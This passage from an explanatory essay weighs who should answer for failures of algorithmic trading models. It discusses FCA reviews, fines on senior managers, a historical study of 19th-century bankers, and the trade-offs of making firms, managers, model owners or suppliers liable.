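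The FCA's August 2025 review of algorithmic trading controls came closer to measuring safety. It found uneven compliance, which suggests that more than five years of the senior managers regime hadn't brought every trading firm up to standard. Citigroup's mistaken order also happened six years after the regime began to apply to banks. Naming senior managers may still have improved the average firm, but nobody knows how the same firms would have done without it.

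Regulators have rarely sanctioned senior managers. In 2018 the FCA and PRA fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter. Abarca's fine is unusual because it concerned a technology failure. In the earlier example, an owner had a reason to test a model only if regulators punished at least 30% of failures. If managers think regulators punish far fewer, most of the pressure on them to test must come from their employers or from the fear of a long investigation.

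History offers a better comparison, though a distant one. Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, studied bankers in New England between 1867 and 1880. New marital property laws protected part of the household wealth of bankers who married after the laws passed, so these bankers had less to lose if their bank failed than those who had married earlier. They found that banks run by the protected managers borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more capital in the depression of the 1870s.

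This is much better evidence that personal exposure makes managers careful, because the laws treated otherwise similar bankers differently. But those bankers could lose family property if their bank failed, while a modern owner risks only a fine or a ban. The bankers were also deciding on loans they could read and understand.

None of the sanctions or reviews compared learned trading models that had named owners with similar models that didn't. The FCA could start by timing kill switch drills at firms with and without named owners. It would have to adjust for firm size, because large firms are more likely to have named owners and also have more staff on duty. A better test would be to introduce named owners at different firms on different dates, much as American regulators did with trading pauses, and check whether drill times or unapproved changes fell at each firm afterwards.

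### Other places to put the responsibility

Regulators don't have to choose one arrangement, but each works best for a different kind of failure:

| Who is responsible | Works best when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The firm | It can afford to pay for the harm | Staff may not feel the penalty |
| One senior manager for all algorithmic trading | The cause is a tight budget or a control that several desks share | The manager may know little about the model |
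| An owner for each model | One model fails and someone must act quickly | The owner may lack power over the cause |
| The supplier | One update affects many firms | The supplier may not know how firms use the model |

Making the firm liable is the simplest option. The regulator doesn't have to work out which employee was at fault, and shareholders have a reason to demand better controls. Firm liability deters less when the firm's capital is small compared with the damage it can do. A fund with £20 million of capital that causes £200 million of losses to other investors can lose only its £20 million. Its managers may take risks they would avoid if their own careers depended on the result.

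A senior manager is well placed to take responsibility for a whole activity because many failures come from decisions that no model owner makes. Only someone senior can pay for a second price feed or make five desks use the same limit on total orders. At Two Sigma, where one weakness affected many models, a senior manager could have closed access to all of them. But a firm still needs someone close to the trading to notice when one model starts behaving oddly.

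Requiring suppliers to test their updates could save much repeated work. Suppose a supplier could find a fault in an update with a £500,000 test. If each of the 60 funds it supplies has to look for the same fault at a cost of £100,000, they spend £6 million between them, and some will miss it. It is cheaper and safer for the supplier to test the update once. However, the supplier can't test how the update works with each fund's own instructions and data, so the funds would still need to run some tests themselves.

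A supplier that had to pay for every trading loss might forbid customers to trade with its models, or charge so much that only large firms could afford them. Narrower duties seem more practical, such as announcing changes in advance, keeping the old version available for a few weeks, and telling customers promptly about known faults. An owner who ignored such a warning would be solely to blame for any resulting loss.
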